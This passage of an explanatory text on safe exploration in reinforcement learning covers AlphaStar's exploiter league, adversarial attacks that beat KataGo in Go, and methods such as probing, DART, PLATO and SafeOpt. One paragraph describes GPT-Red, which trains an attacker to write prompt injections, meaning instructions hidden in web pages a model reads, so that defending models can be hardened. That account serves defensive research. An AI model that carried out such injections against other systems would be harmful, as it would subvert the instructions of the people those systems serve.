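For the four players in a typical starting layout, this chance was between 38% and 46%. Even in the best case, in the middle of an empty board, it was 16%. In a narrow corridor, only one of the 1.95 million sequences led to safety.

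These risks add up over a game. A learner may need eight bombs just to clear a path to its opponents, and with a 40% chance of dying from each bomb, it survives all eight only 1.7% of the time. Even then, it gets no reward until the opponents are dead. That reward is often misleading, because many wins come from opponents blowing themselves up, and the learner gets credit for whatever it happened to be doing.

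Gao and colleagues added a rule that removes moves certain to be fatal. For each possible move, a short search finds the fewest steps needed to get clear of all the bombs and compares that with the time left before they explode. The learner, which uses PPO, chooses only among the remaining moves. They trained it first against opponents that never moved. It learned this task with the rule, but without it didn't succeed once in 400,000 games (5,000 rounds of 80).

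The trained players then faced SimpleAgent, the benchmark's rule-based opponent. They won about 42% of games against three copies of it, where an equally strong player would win about 25%. In team games they won 70%. They did this without ever training against an opponent that moved, so their earlier weakness was largely that they died too soon to learn anything else.

The rule was easy to write because the game's designers specify exactly when a bomb explodes and how far its flames reach. Nobody has an equally exact list of fatal commands for a helicopter. Even in the game, the rule can't rule out every fatal move, because it treats bombs and opponents as stationary.

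Such knowledge can also come from a demonstrator, which doesn't have to be an expert. *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (2019) used a weak planner, which simulates a limited number of continuations before each move, to guide the learner away from catastrophic actions. The learner learned faster from a planner that simulated 75 continuations than from one that simulated 150. This resembles Epstein's finding that the best player isn't always the best trainer, but it may simply be because a planner that does half the work per move can demonstrate about twice as many moves in the same time.

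More recent Pommerman work also keeps weaker opponents in training. *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman* (2024) first taught its program basic skills through a series of easier tasks, then had a population of eight agents play each other. Five were learning, and the other three were the rule-based opponents from the first stage, which the researchers kept so that the learners wouldn't lose the ability to beat them. An agent whose win rate fell below 45% became a candidate for replacement by a stronger one.

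### AlphaStar's exploiters

In StarCraft II, two players build bases and armies in real time, each seeing only part of the map. A player chooses from about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and makes thousands of these choices before learning who won. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes training a program to play the full game at the level of the best human players. DeepMind concluded that even a strong self-play system would have almost no chance of finding successful strategies without some prior knowledge.

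Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give the example of a program that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, it does worse than before, so it goes back to ground units. It would have to get thousands of steps right by chance to find out that aircraft can win.

The researchers therefore started with 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They wanted variety as well as skill, and trained the program to imitate these players before it learned from its own games. During that later learning, they penalized it for moving too far from human play and sometimes rewarded it for following a strategy sampled from the recordings. A smaller experiment compared versions with more and more human data:

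| Version | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| No human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| With a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| With rewards for following human strategies as well | 1,540 |

On this scale, a player that never acts is rated 0, and the game's "very easy" built-in opponent is rated 418. Starting from human play helped, but most of the later gain came from continuing to use the human data during reinforcement learning. A program that uses demonstrations only at the start can soon drop the strategies it doesn't yet play well.

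Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that plays rock learns to switch to paper, then scissors, then rock again. In another of the small experiments, a program trained only by self-play reached a rating of 1,519, but its win rate against the past version it did worst against averaged 46%. Mixing self-play with games against past versions gave a similar rating, 1,540, and raised that win rate to 71%.

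The past versions didn't all get equal attention. If the program beats an opponent with probability x, it meets that opponent in proportion to

f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ

where p sets how strongly the program concentrates on difficult opponents. Take three opponents that it beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. With p = 2, it plays them in about 1%, 23% and 76% of these games.

This still leaves weaknesses that no past version happens to expose. Vinyals and colleagues therefore trained *exploiters*, agents whose purpose is to find weaknesses in others. DeepMind compares them to a friend who helps a player practise by using one particular strategy, and who doesn't need to be good against anyone else. The full system, which the researchers called a league, had three kinds of agent:

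- The three *main agents*, one for each of the game's races, had to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players, with more games against the difficult ones. The remaining 15% were normally against opponents they had forgotten how to beat and against past exploiters.
- The three *main exploiters* looked for weaknesses in the main agents. If they won less than 20% of the time, they practised against earlier versions for part of their games.
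- The six *league exploiters* looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

When a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reached a time limit, the system saved a copy as a permanent opponent. It then reset the exploiter to the original model that imitated human play, so that it would search for new strategies. League exploiters had a 25% chance of being reset each time the system saved a copy of them.

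In the small experiment, adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The finished AlphaStar placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. As the main agents improved over the 44 days of training, the main exploiters did worse, which suggests that weaknesses were getting harder to find.

The league applied Epstein's recommendation of play at many levels, but its opponents deliberately searched for gaps, which random moves find only by luck. It also needed an enormous number of games. Each of the twelve agents in training played 16,000 matches at once, which was possible only because the opponents were programs and losses did no harm.

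The human rankings don't prove that the exploiters found every weakness. AlphaStar played anonymously, so people couldn't study it over many games, and Vinyals and colleagues say these matches didn't directly measure how easily a repeat opponent could exploit it. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional who had lost five games to an earlier version, said he could still spot some weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later found that giving exploiters specific goals made them much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters.

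### Blind spots in Go

KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by self-play and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat it. Each adversary played a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When planning ahead, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

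The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search ahead, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing at the wrong time, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

A second adversary, trained against the corrected program, found a deeper weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo usually rated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before it. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. At ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour, the adversary still won 72%.

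It was nevertheless a poor Go player, and amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from its games and won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without a computer's help. He even won after giving KataGo nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

This weakness shows how games differ from helicopter flight. By the simulation lemma, a model can be wrong about states that a policy almost never visits and still predict that policy's performance well. In self-play, KataGo presumably seldom met such rings, so misjudging them did little harm to its results. But an opponent can steer the game towards them. The relevant states in a game therefore depend on what opponents might do, and data from one kind of opponent aren't enough to determine which of the missing states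 matter.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the ring attack under way. The original adversary then almost never won. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and a more thorough one. In the second, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, with 18% of KataGo's games in each round against the latest adversary. After both repairs, new adversaries still won:

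| Repaired program | New adversary | Positions per move | Adversary's wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring positions added, December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions added, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions added, May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
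| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |

The adversary in the last row needed less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. The repairs made attacks require more computation, especially when KataGo searched deeply. But most successful attacks were variations on the same ring, with a different size, shape or interior. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, while KataGo seemed to learn each one separately.

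Adding the missing positions isn't enough if the program doesn't generalize from them. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer, but ring attacks beat that too. They consider self-play a likely cause, though they haven't shown this directly. A program that always plays an equally strong copy of itself, with the same way of judging positions, has little incentive to explore others. Wang and colleagues suggest that training against a population of opponents, as in AlphaStar's league, might help, though it would take more computing power.

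*GPT-Red* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. It trains an attacker to write prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page. The attacker gets no reward for an invalid attack, and the defending models train against the attacks it finds. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find stronger and more varied attacks, and the defenders' resistance rose fairly steadily on tests not used in training. Training against several defenders at once also made the attacks more diverse. The experience with Go suggests also testing the finished model by training a fresh attacker against it, since KataGo had likewise learned to beat every adversary it trained with.

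### Table tennis against people

A robot that plays table tennis can't practise only in simulation, because its designers don't know in advance which balls people will hit to it. It also needs data from real opponents, who tire and have limited time. Google DeepMind researchers recorded the position, speed and spin of balls in human play, trained a robot arm in simulation to return them, and then had it play people. They added the new balls to the collection and repeated the training and play. As the robot improved, rallies lasted longer and people tried different shots, which supplied balls missing from the earlier data.

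In 2024, the robot played 29 new human opponents and won 13 of the matches. It beat all the beginners and 55% of the intermediate players but lost to every advanced player. Its better opponents noticed that it was weak against heavy backspin and exploited this.

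## Deliberately suboptimal policies that gather information

In a game, the opponent pushes the learner into positions it would not have chosen, but a machine working alone has no opponent. If its controller works well, the machine stays close to its usual states, and after a while new data add almost nothing. To get more informative data, the designers have to make the controller deliberately depart from the best actions it has found.

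### A good controller can be a poor experiment

Suppose a machine has a single state x, such as a helicopter's sideways drift, and a single control u. At each step

x′ = ax + bu + w

where x′ is the next state, a is the share of the drift that carries over, b is the strength of the control, and w is random noise, such as wind, with standard deviation σ. The engineers know neither a nor b. Their baseline controller pushes against the drift in proportion to its size, u = −kx, which gives

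x′ = (a − bk)x + w

Because u always depends on x in the same way, the engineers can determine only a − bk from the records. If a = b = 1 and k = 0.5, they learn only that half of any drift carries over, however long the machine runs. They would get the same data if a were 0.5 and b were 0, so that the control did nothing, or if a were 0 and b were −1, so that it pushed the wrong way.

This matters when engineers try to improve the controller. With σ = 1, the variance of x is 1.33. In the real system, raising k to 1 would cancel each drift and cut the variance to 1. In the system with the reversed control, the same change would make a − bk equal to 1, and the variance would grow without limit. Even after years of smooth operation, the engineers could not tell which would happen.

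The remedy is *probing*. The engineers add a small random amount v, with standard deviation s, to each command, so that u = −kx + v. The next state now includes bv, and since they know v, they can estimate b by regression. After T steps the standard error is

σ / (s√T)

With σ = 1, s = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the standard error is 0.1, small enough to easily rule out b = 0 and b = −1. Probing raises the variance of x from 1.333 to 1.347, or about 1%. If the estimate of b came out one standard error too low, at 0.9, the engineers would set k to about 1.06 and get a variance of 1.003, almost the best possible. In about 400 steps, the better controller would save as much squared drift as all the probing had added.

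*Information gain* is the amount of uncertainty that an experiment is expected to remove. If the engineers start with a standard deviation of τ for b and know nothing about a, the gain about b, in bits, is

½ log₂(1 + τ²s²T/σ²)

For τ = 1, the probe above yields 3.3 bits, compared with zero without a probe. Each further bit halves the remaining uncertainty.

Since the gain depends on s²T, a probe ten times as strong provides the same information in 100 steps instead of 10,000, and it adds the same total squared drift. But if the noise follows a bell curve and damage begins when the drift exceeds 5, the weak probe adds about 0.015 expected damaging steps over the whole experiment, while the strong one adds about 0.22. The long, weak probe is therefore safer here, as long as the machine doesn't change during the experiment.

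### Dual control and test signals

The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum named this problem *dual control* around 1960, because each command has to both steer the system and provide information about it. In principle, a controller can find the best compromise by valuing each command partly for how much its result will improve later commands. But the plan has to cover everything the controller might learn, so the exact calculation is possible only for tiny problems.

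Caution alone doesn't make a learner safe for long. A common shortcut is to design a controller that allows for uncertainty about b without planning to reduce it. The more uncertain its estimate of b, the more weakly the controller acts. Weak actions provide little information about b, so the estimate can stay uncertain and the controller can hardly act at all. Engineers call this the turn-off effect.

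In practice, engineers usually design test signals in advance to be *persistently exciting*, meaning varied enough to determine all the unknown quantities. A sine wave of one frequency, for example, can determine only two. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) recounts that control researchers came to require this after they fitted a model, optimised a controller for it, and found that the system moved into regions where it was unstable. White noise meets the requirement because it can produce any disturbance with some probability, including one that breaks the machine.

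Engineers therefore prefer signals with a strict size limit. In a flight test, a pilot may push a control one way and then the other for the same length of time. This "doublet" shows how the aircraft responds and leaves it roughly where it started. In a chemical plant, operators may switch a valve between 49% and 51% open in an irregular sequence. The product stays within its specification, and the irregular timing triggers both fast and slow responses.

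### How much an experiment may cost

Someone has to decide how much performance to give up for information. The simplest setting for this decision is a *bandit*, a repeated choice among actions with unknown average rewards, in which one round doesn't affect the next. A *conservative bandit* adds a baseline action and requires that the learner's total reward at every point be at least a fixed share, say 95%, of what the baseline would have earned.

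Suppose the baseline earns 10 per round and an untried action could earn as little as 0. After n safe rounds the learner has 10n. If it then explores and earns nothing, it stays within the budget only if

10n ≥ 0.95 × 10(n + 1)

so n must be at least 19. The learner can afford one exploratory round after 19 safe ones. If that round does earn 0, it has to play safe for another 19. If it earns 8, the learner has used only 2 of the 10 it had saved, and it can explore again in round 24. If it earns 10 or more, the learner can explore again immediately, so a good alternative soon pays for its own testing.

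The budget makes sense for losses that later rounds can make up, but it doesn't rule out a catastrophe, so irrecoverable states need a separate rule. If a crash gives a reward of −10,000, the budget forbids any risk of one for the first 20,019 rounds and then allows a command that is certain to cause one. If the crash destroys the only helicopter, no amount of saved reward can make up for it. A learner that treats the wreck as one round worth 0 would accept it in round 20, when its total is 190. From round 21 on, it earns nothing and stays below the 95% line.

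### Small noise around a baseline

García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, extended probing to tasks with many states. Their algorithm, PI-SRL, needs a baseline policy that is safe but far from optimal, and a simple hand-written controller will do. The program keeps a memory of cases, each with a state, an action to take there, and an estimate V of the future reward. Its risk function is

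ϱ(s) = 0 if the nearest stored state is closer than θ, and 1 otherwise

Because "risk" here means unfamiliarity, the program needs no list of dangerous states or experience of crashes. But it also can't detect a danger right next to states it knows.

In its first stage, PI-SRL copies the baseline, starting with an empty memory. In a known state, it repeats the action of the nearest stored case. In an unknown state, the baseline acts and PI-SRL stores the action as a new case. This works much better than recording the baseline. On a simulated helicopter, a policy built from 600,000 cases recorded over 100 baseline flights kept crashing, whereas PI-SRL copied the baseline without crashes using at most 49,735 cases. This is probably because the copy does much of the flying itself, so its small errors lead to new states, and the baseline then supplies actions for those states.

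The second stage looks for improvements:

1. In a known state, the program takes the stored action plus random noise with standard deviation σ.
2. In an unknown state, the baseline takes over until the program is back in a known one.
3. After each flight, the program discards the data unless the total reward was within 5% of the best flight so far.
4. From the flights it keeps, it adds the unknown states to memory. In known states, it replaces the stored action with the noisy one if things went better than expected, that is, if r + γV(s′) − V(s) is positive, where r is the reward, s′ the next state and γ the discount factor.

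The helicopter had 12 state variables and four controls, and had to hover in wind for 6,000 steps. Drifting more than 20 metres off target or tilting more than 30 degrees counted as a crash. In the table, the rewards for the learning methods are averages over 5,000 flights, including the early ones. The evolutionary method had won a 2009 competition on this task.

| Method | Average reward per flight | Crashes |
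| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | −78,036 | None |
| PI-SRL, σ = 0.0009 | −36,020 | None |
| PI-SRL, σ = 0.009 | −15,140 | Few |
| Evolutionary method | −14,260 | Significantly more |

García and Fernández describe performance at the lower noise level as weak, but that level still cut the baseline's penalty by more than half without a crash. Most of the remaining improvement required enough noise to crash the helicopter occasionally. They suggest choosing σ by starting with a tiny value and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage is too high. If the damage becomes too high first, the designers have found the limit by exceeding it, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

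The results also depend on where the danger lies. A helicopter that hovers well stays near the target, far from the crash limits. In a car-parking task, however, the shortest route ran close to an obstacle. The noise level that earned the highest reward caused about 79 collisions in 500 attempts, while a level that caused none hardly improved on the baseline.

Natural disturbances cannot replace deliberate probing. When the researchers tripled the random noise in the car's steering and set σ to 0, the car kept colliding because the disturbances carried it into unfamiliar states. The program improved only slightly because it never deliberately varied its stored actions. Similarly, the noise w in the linear example moves the state without revealing the control's effect.

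Another weakness is that the risk function jumps from 0 to 1. By the time a falling helicopter reaches an unknown state, the baseline may be unable to save it. García and Fernández (2019), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replaced the jump with a smooth curve:

ϱ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(k/θ)(d − θ + θ/k)))

where d is the distance to the nearest stored state and k now sets the steepness. (Their printed formula has the opposite sign on the last θ/k, but their explanation and results fit this version.) At each step the baseline acts with probability ϱ. With θ = 0.3 and k = 6, that is about 5% of the time at a distance of 0.1, 50% at 0.25 and 73% at 0.3.

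With k = 6 and the noise at 0.009, the level at which PI-SRL had crashed, the helicopter didn't crash in ten runs of 5,000 flights, and its reward was similar. At 95% confidence, those 50,000 flights are compatible with a crash rate of up to about 1 in 17,000. However, the researchers chose this noise level because it had given PI-SRL its highest reward, in experiments that included crashes. Crashes returned at k = 12, where the curve is again close to a jump. The method also depends on the quality of the baseline. With baselines that sometimes crashed, the new algorithm crashed too, though far less often than PI-SRL.

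### When random noise is enough

PI-SRL assumes that similar states call for similar actions and that similar actions have similar effects. If so, small improvements can add up, because each one shifts the stored action slightly and the noise then explores around the new action. In the parking task, the program eventually moved its whole route to the other side of the obstacle, though at the noise level that caused many collisions. Random noise also works well when there are few unknowns, as in the linear example, and when the baseline operates far from any danger.

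Adding noise works badly when a useful experiment takes several unusual actions in a row, as in the combination lock. More noise makes such a sequence more likely, but it also makes everything else the program does more dangerous. With little noise, the program can get stuck on a policy that no small change improves, even if a much better one exists.

If the designers can tolerate only a fixed total variance and spread it evenly over 17 controls, each control gets a seventeenth of it. Measuring each effect with the same precision then takes 17 times as much data as it would if that control had all the variance. With many controls, concentrating the noise where the learner needs it is more useful than spreading it evenly.

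### Mistakes made on purpose

A learner that copies an expert needs noise for a different reason, which is to get examples of recovering from mistakes. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau trained a neural network called ALVINN to steer a vehicle from camera images by imitating a human driver. It tended to drift towards the edge of the road and couldn't recover, because a driver who stays in the lane never demonstrates how to get back into it. Pomerleau used a computer to shift the recorded images so that the vehicle appeared off centre, and paired each image with the steering that would correct the error.

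A learner that can recover from its mistakes spends much less time off course. Suppose a learner makes a mistake in 1% of steps. In a 100-step drive, it is off course for about one step on average if it always recovers by the next step, and for about 37 if it never recovers.

The original DAgger algorithm lets the learner make real mistakes. The expert and the learner share control at random, and the expert's share shrinks to zero over the rounds of training. The expert labels each state they reach with the action it would have taken, and the learner trains on all the data collected so far. The data therefore cover the states that the learner's own errors lead to. But a partly trained policy has to run on the real machine, and Laskey and colleagues add that human experts find it tedious to correct the learner's actions.

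The DART method leaves the expert in control but adds noise to the expert's commands. The expert then has to correct the resulting errors, which gives the learner examples of recovery. The training data contain the commands the expert intended, so the learner doesn't copy the noise, unlike Epstein's game program, which could copy a fallible trainer's blunders.

The noise should resemble the mistakes that the learner will make. DART trains a first version of the learner and compares its commands û with the expert's commands u* in the same states. It then draws the noise from a normal distribution with covariance

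Σ = average of (û − u*)(û − u*)ᵀ

If the learner makes large errors in steering and small ones in braking, the noise will mainly disturb the steering. The designers then scale the noise to match the total error they expect from the finished policy. They have to guess this number, because the finished policy depends on data they haven't collected yet.

The mathematical argument for adding noise is that it makes the data cover more actions. Without noise, an expert that always acts the same way in a given state provides no data on any other action. If the learner departs from the expert at all, the usual measure of the difference between their behaviour becomes infinite, and the bound on the learner's error becomes useless. Noise makes the measure finite, but it provides no benefit if the learner can copy the expert perfectly.

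Laskey and colleagues tested DART on four simulated walking and running robots, and it matched DAgger's final performance on all of them. On the humanoid, the hardest of the four, DART lowered the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, whereas the policies that DAgger ran received over 80% less reward than the expert. Adding equal noise to every control performed poorly and led to unsafe policies, which supports matching the noise to the learner's errors.

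They also had four people teach a real robot to reach a mustard bottle behind other objects in a cupboard. Each person gave ten ordinary demonstrations, followed by 30 more with each method. The success rate was 49% without noise, 79% with moderate noise and 72% with twice that much. The researchers suggest that the stronger noise may have been too much for the people to handle. A disturbed demonstration is useful only if the demonstrator can still correct it, which limits how much noise the method can add. If a helicopter is flying near the ground, a disturbance the pilot can't correct would cause the crash that the method is meant to avoid.

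### A separate policy to collect the data

Another option is to have a controller with more information than the learner collect the data. *PLATO* (Kahn, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) trained a neural network to fly a simulated quadrotor through a canyon and a forest. The network received the aircraft's orientation, velocity and rate of turn, plus either 30 laser distances or a camera image of 5 by 20 pixels. Its teacher was a planning program that also had the aircraft's exact position and a model of its physics, and replanned at every step.

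During training, only the teacher flies. To reach the states that the network's own mistakes would lead to, it partly imitates the network. At each step it chooses its policy π to minimise

J(π) + λ · D(π, π_θ)

where J is the expected cost of the rest of the flight, π_θ is the network's current policy, D measures how much the two policies differ, and λ sets the strength of the imitation. The network then trains on the actions that the teacher would have taken without the imitation term. The behaviour policy is therefore deliberately worse than the policy the network learns to copy.

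How far the teacher goes along with the network depends on the danger. For a single control, the compromise is roughly

u = (h·u* + m·û) / (h + m)

where u* is the teacher's best command, û is the network's, h measures how steeply the cost rises away from u*, and m is the strength of the imitation. Let m = 1. In open air, where h might be 0.25, the teacher goes 80% of the way to the network's command. Close to a tree, where h might be 9, it goes only 10%.

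Kahn and colleagues report that PLATO averaged less than one crash per two minutes of training flight, about the same as when the teacher ignored the network. DAgger led to many more crashes once the network did more of the flying. The difference was clearest when they switched training from the canyon to the forest halfway through. The network couldn't yet fly among trees, so methods that put it in control caused many crashes, while the PLATO teacher imitated it less. PLATO also learned faster, and its final policies were as good or better.

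PLATO still requires prior knowledge, because its teacher needs a usable physical model and, during training, equipment that measures the aircraft's true state. Both are realistic for a quadrotor in a laboratory, but the crash rate would be too high for most real aircraft and can't fall much below the teacher's.

*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) studied the case where nobody knows the task in advance. Its method, SaGui, first trains a "guide" in a simulator or laboratory where accidents are acceptable. The guide gets no task reward. It is rewarded for the distance it moves at each step, plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, and must keep its expected safety cost within a limit.

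The reward for distance was important because a guide trained only to act unpredictably was safe but explored a small area, and learners that used it took longer to find good policies. Random actions cover little ground because many of the steps cancel out. After 100 one-metre steps in random directions, a robot is typically about 10 metres from its start, compared with 100 metres if it moves in a straight line.

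Once the designers reveal the real task, a "student" learns it with the guide's help. The student acts until the first unsafe event, and then the guide takes over for the rest of the attempt. The student also gets a bonus for acting like the guide, whose weight rises when the student is over the safety limit and falls when it is under.

In three navigation tasks built with Safety Gym's software, the student and guide together kept the average cost within the limit throughout training. Only one competing method did so, and it relied on an expert already trained on the final task. Continuing to train a pre-trained safe policy didn't keep the program safe. When the student collected all the data, the cost exceeded the limit early on. Letting the guide collect it all was safe, but then the student failed to learn a safe, high-scoring policy of its own. The student needed data from the places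 its own policy visits, as the results on coverage would suggest.

SaGui's definition of safety allows a few unsafe actions per attempt, and the guide steps in only after one has happened. That is reasonable for minor events like brushing against a vase, but useless for a crash. SOOPER, covered in the next section, is designed to switch to its cautious policy before the harm occurs. SaGui's theoretical guarantee also requires any given behaviour to be equally unsafe, on average, in the training environment and the real one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that otherwise the guide may provide no useful safety information. They don't count accidents during the guide's own training, on the grounds that one guide can serve many later tasks.

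### A fixed policy that works at the edge of known territory

All these methods update the learner between attempts, and each update can change its behaviour in ways that nobody has checked. In *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) instead train a single policy offline and keep it fixed during use. The policy does its task and also collects data from the edge of the region where the designers' simulator is reliable. The designers later use those data to improve the simulator or train the next policy.

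The method needs an uncertainty function U(s), an upper limit on how wrong the simulator could be in state s. The designers choose a moderate level, U_mid, and the policy should spend time in states where U is close to it. Rewarding the policy only for being in those states doesn't work well, because a robot can collect the reward by staying in one such state, where a thousand records are hardly more useful than a few.

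Roknilamouki and colleagues therefore reward movement. For a step Δs, they add to the task reward

r′ = α(s) ∇U·Δs + β(s) (W∇U)·Δs

Here ∇U points in the direction of fastest-rising uncertainty, and W turns that direction by 90 degrees to point along the edge. The weights are α = tanh(U_mid − U) and β = 1 − |α|. In familiar territory, with U one unit below U_mid, α is 0.76 and β is 0.24, so the robot earns reward mostly for heading towards the unknown. On the edge, α is 0 and β is 1, so it earns reward only for moving along the edge. One unit beyond the edge, α is −0.76, which rewards turning back.

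The second term prevents parking. If the reward depended only on changes in uncertainty, a robot travelling along the edge would get none, because U stays the same, and the rewards over any round trip would add up to zero. The researchers prove that, for small steps, the first term also nearly cancels out over a long run. The policy then maximises the task reward plus its movement along the edge, and the designers can adjust the balance between the two by scaling W.

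They tested this on a simulated robot moving in two dimensions around an area where the simulator was unreliable. With the simpler reward for being near the edge, the robot stayed near one part of it, and its back-and-forth movements cancelled out. With the new reward, it circled the whole area. When the researchers added a goal to reach before time ran out, the robot circled first and headed for the goal near the end.

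This is a small test of an idea with obvious gaps. The researchers wrote the uncertainty function by hand, and an estimated one would need careful calibration before it could serve as an upper limit. In more than two dimensions, there are many ways to move along an edge, and the robot might keep repeating one loop that covers little of it. The researchers suggest training a policy that can follow many values of W and switching between them.

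The main safety argument for a fixed policy is that engineers can test it thoroughly before using it, but they would test it in the simulator, which is least reliable in the places this policy steers the robot toward. The uncertainty function also measures the simulator's errors rather than danger, so U_mid is a safe target only if there is good reason to think the robot can recover from everything at that level. In the experiment, the trained robot still stepped into the unsafe area at a low rate.

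## Exploring within a region known to be safe

Several methods estimate safety directly, because a state can be dangerous even if a simulator models it accurately. The program starts from a few states or settings that the designers know to be safe, measures how safe they are, and works out which untried neighbours must be safe too. The *safe set* contains everything currently judged safe with high probability. The program explores only inside this set, which grows as measurements come in.

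### How the safe set grows

Suppose a machine has one setting, x, and a safety score that must not fall below 0. At x = 0 the engineers measure a score of 1.0, and they know that the score changes by at most 2 per unit of x. The score at a distance of 0.5 is therefore at least 1.0 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, so the engineers know that every setting within 0.5 is safe, even though they have tested only x = 0. They then test x = 0.5 and measure a score of 0.8. From there, x can increase by another 0.8 / 2 = 0.4 before the score could fall below 0, so the safe set now extends to 0.9.

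In general, an untried setting x′ is safe if some tested setting x satisfies

q(x) − L · |x′ − x| ≥ h

where q is the safety score, h the threshold and L the fastest rate at which the score can change, called the *Lipschitz constant*.

Testing next at x = 0.9 could enlarge the safe set, but testing at x = 0.1 could not, because the score there is at most 1.2, which guarantees safety only up to 0.7. The steps get shorter near danger, so if the reading at 0.9 is 0.1, the set grows only to 0.95. Noise also shortens the steps. If the reading of 0.8 could be off by 0.2, the engineers can rely on only 0.6, and the set extends to 0.8 instead of 0.9.

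### SafeOpt

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm called SafeOpt. It looks for the setting with the highest score while testing only settings whose score is above the threshold. It models the unknown score as a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby settings tend to have similar scores. A formula called the *kernel* specifies how quickly the similarity fades with distance. After each reading, the model gives every setting a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the program computes an interval

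μ(x) ± √β · σ(x)

where β controls how cautious it is. Each round has four steps:

1. The program adds a setting to the safe set if the rule above certifies it, using the low end of the interval in place of q(x).
2. It finds the *expanders*, the safe settings where a reading at the high end of the interval would certify something new.
3. It finds the possible *maximisers*, the safe settings that could still turn out to be the best.
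4. It tests the expander or maximiser with the widest interval.

The expanders matter because SafeOpt may need to test mediocre settings before it can reach a much better one. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a version that always tested the most promising safe setting. That version sometimes skipped poor settings at the edge of the safe set and got stuck at a local optimum. They also tested SafeOpt on film ratings and on recorded data from electrical stimulation of rats with spinal injuries, where bad electrode settings are often painful. SafeOpt very rarely chose anything below the safety threshold, while an ordinary optimiser soon did.

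Their theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every tested setting is safe, and after a finite number of rounds the program knows a setting within ε of the best one it could safely reach. It assumes that at least one setting is safe from the start, that the noise is bounded, and that the engineers know both L and a number B, which limits how irregular the score can be under the chosen kernel. It also requires

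β = 2B + 300 γ ln³(t/δ)

where t is the number of readings and γ the most information that t readings could provide.

This is extremely cautious. With δ = 0.05 and γ held at 1, the interval extends more than 200 standard deviations either way by the tenth reading. If each reading at x = 0.5 is accurate to about 0.1, the engineers would need roughly 8,000 readings there before the low end of the interval rose above 0 and the safe set could grow past 0.5. With an interval of two standard deviations either way, one reading is enough to extend the safe set to 0.8. Practitioners therefore use something like two standard deviations, and the theorem no longer applies to their method.

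Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used SafeOpt to tune the controller of a real quadrotor. They began with a safe controller that flew poorly and treated each flight as one reading of performance. A controller counted as safe if its performance stayed above a threshold. They reasoned that an unstable controller would score much lower over a long enough flight. Their version also removed the need for the Lipschitz constant L, which limits how quickly performance can change between settings. Instead, a setting was considered safe if the low end of its own confidence interval was above the threshold. To find expanders, the safe settings that might reveal more safe settings if tested, the program added an imaginary reading at the high end of a setting's interval and recomputed the model. The method found a better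 controller without a failure. Ordinary optimisers often try unstable controllers early on, because settings far from the starting point provide the most information. Berkenkamp (2016) extended SafeOpt to handle several safety constraints, so engineers no longer have to express every danger through one performance score.

With a margin of two standard deviations, a setting exactly at the edge of the safe set still has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, if the model is right. Thirty independent tests at the edge would have about a 50% chance of including at least one unsafe setting. Most tests aren't at the edge, so the real risk is lower, but it still grows with each test.

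### Getting there and back

A quadrotor can land between tests and take off with any new setting, but a rover has to drive to each place it measures and may find no way back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* addresses this with SafeMDP, an algorithm that lets the rover enter a state only if the state is safe, the rover can reach it from the current safe set, and the rover can return entirely through safe states. Moldovan and Abbeel's ergodicity condition has the same purpose, but their program solves a large optimisation problem at every step. SafeMDP needs less computation because it assumes that the result of each move is known and only the safety of the moves is uncertain.

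The program picks the expander it is least certain about and drives there by the shortest safe route. Under assumptions like SafeOpt's, with probability at least 1 − δ, it makes no unsafe moves and explores everything it can safely reach, up to the accuracy ε.

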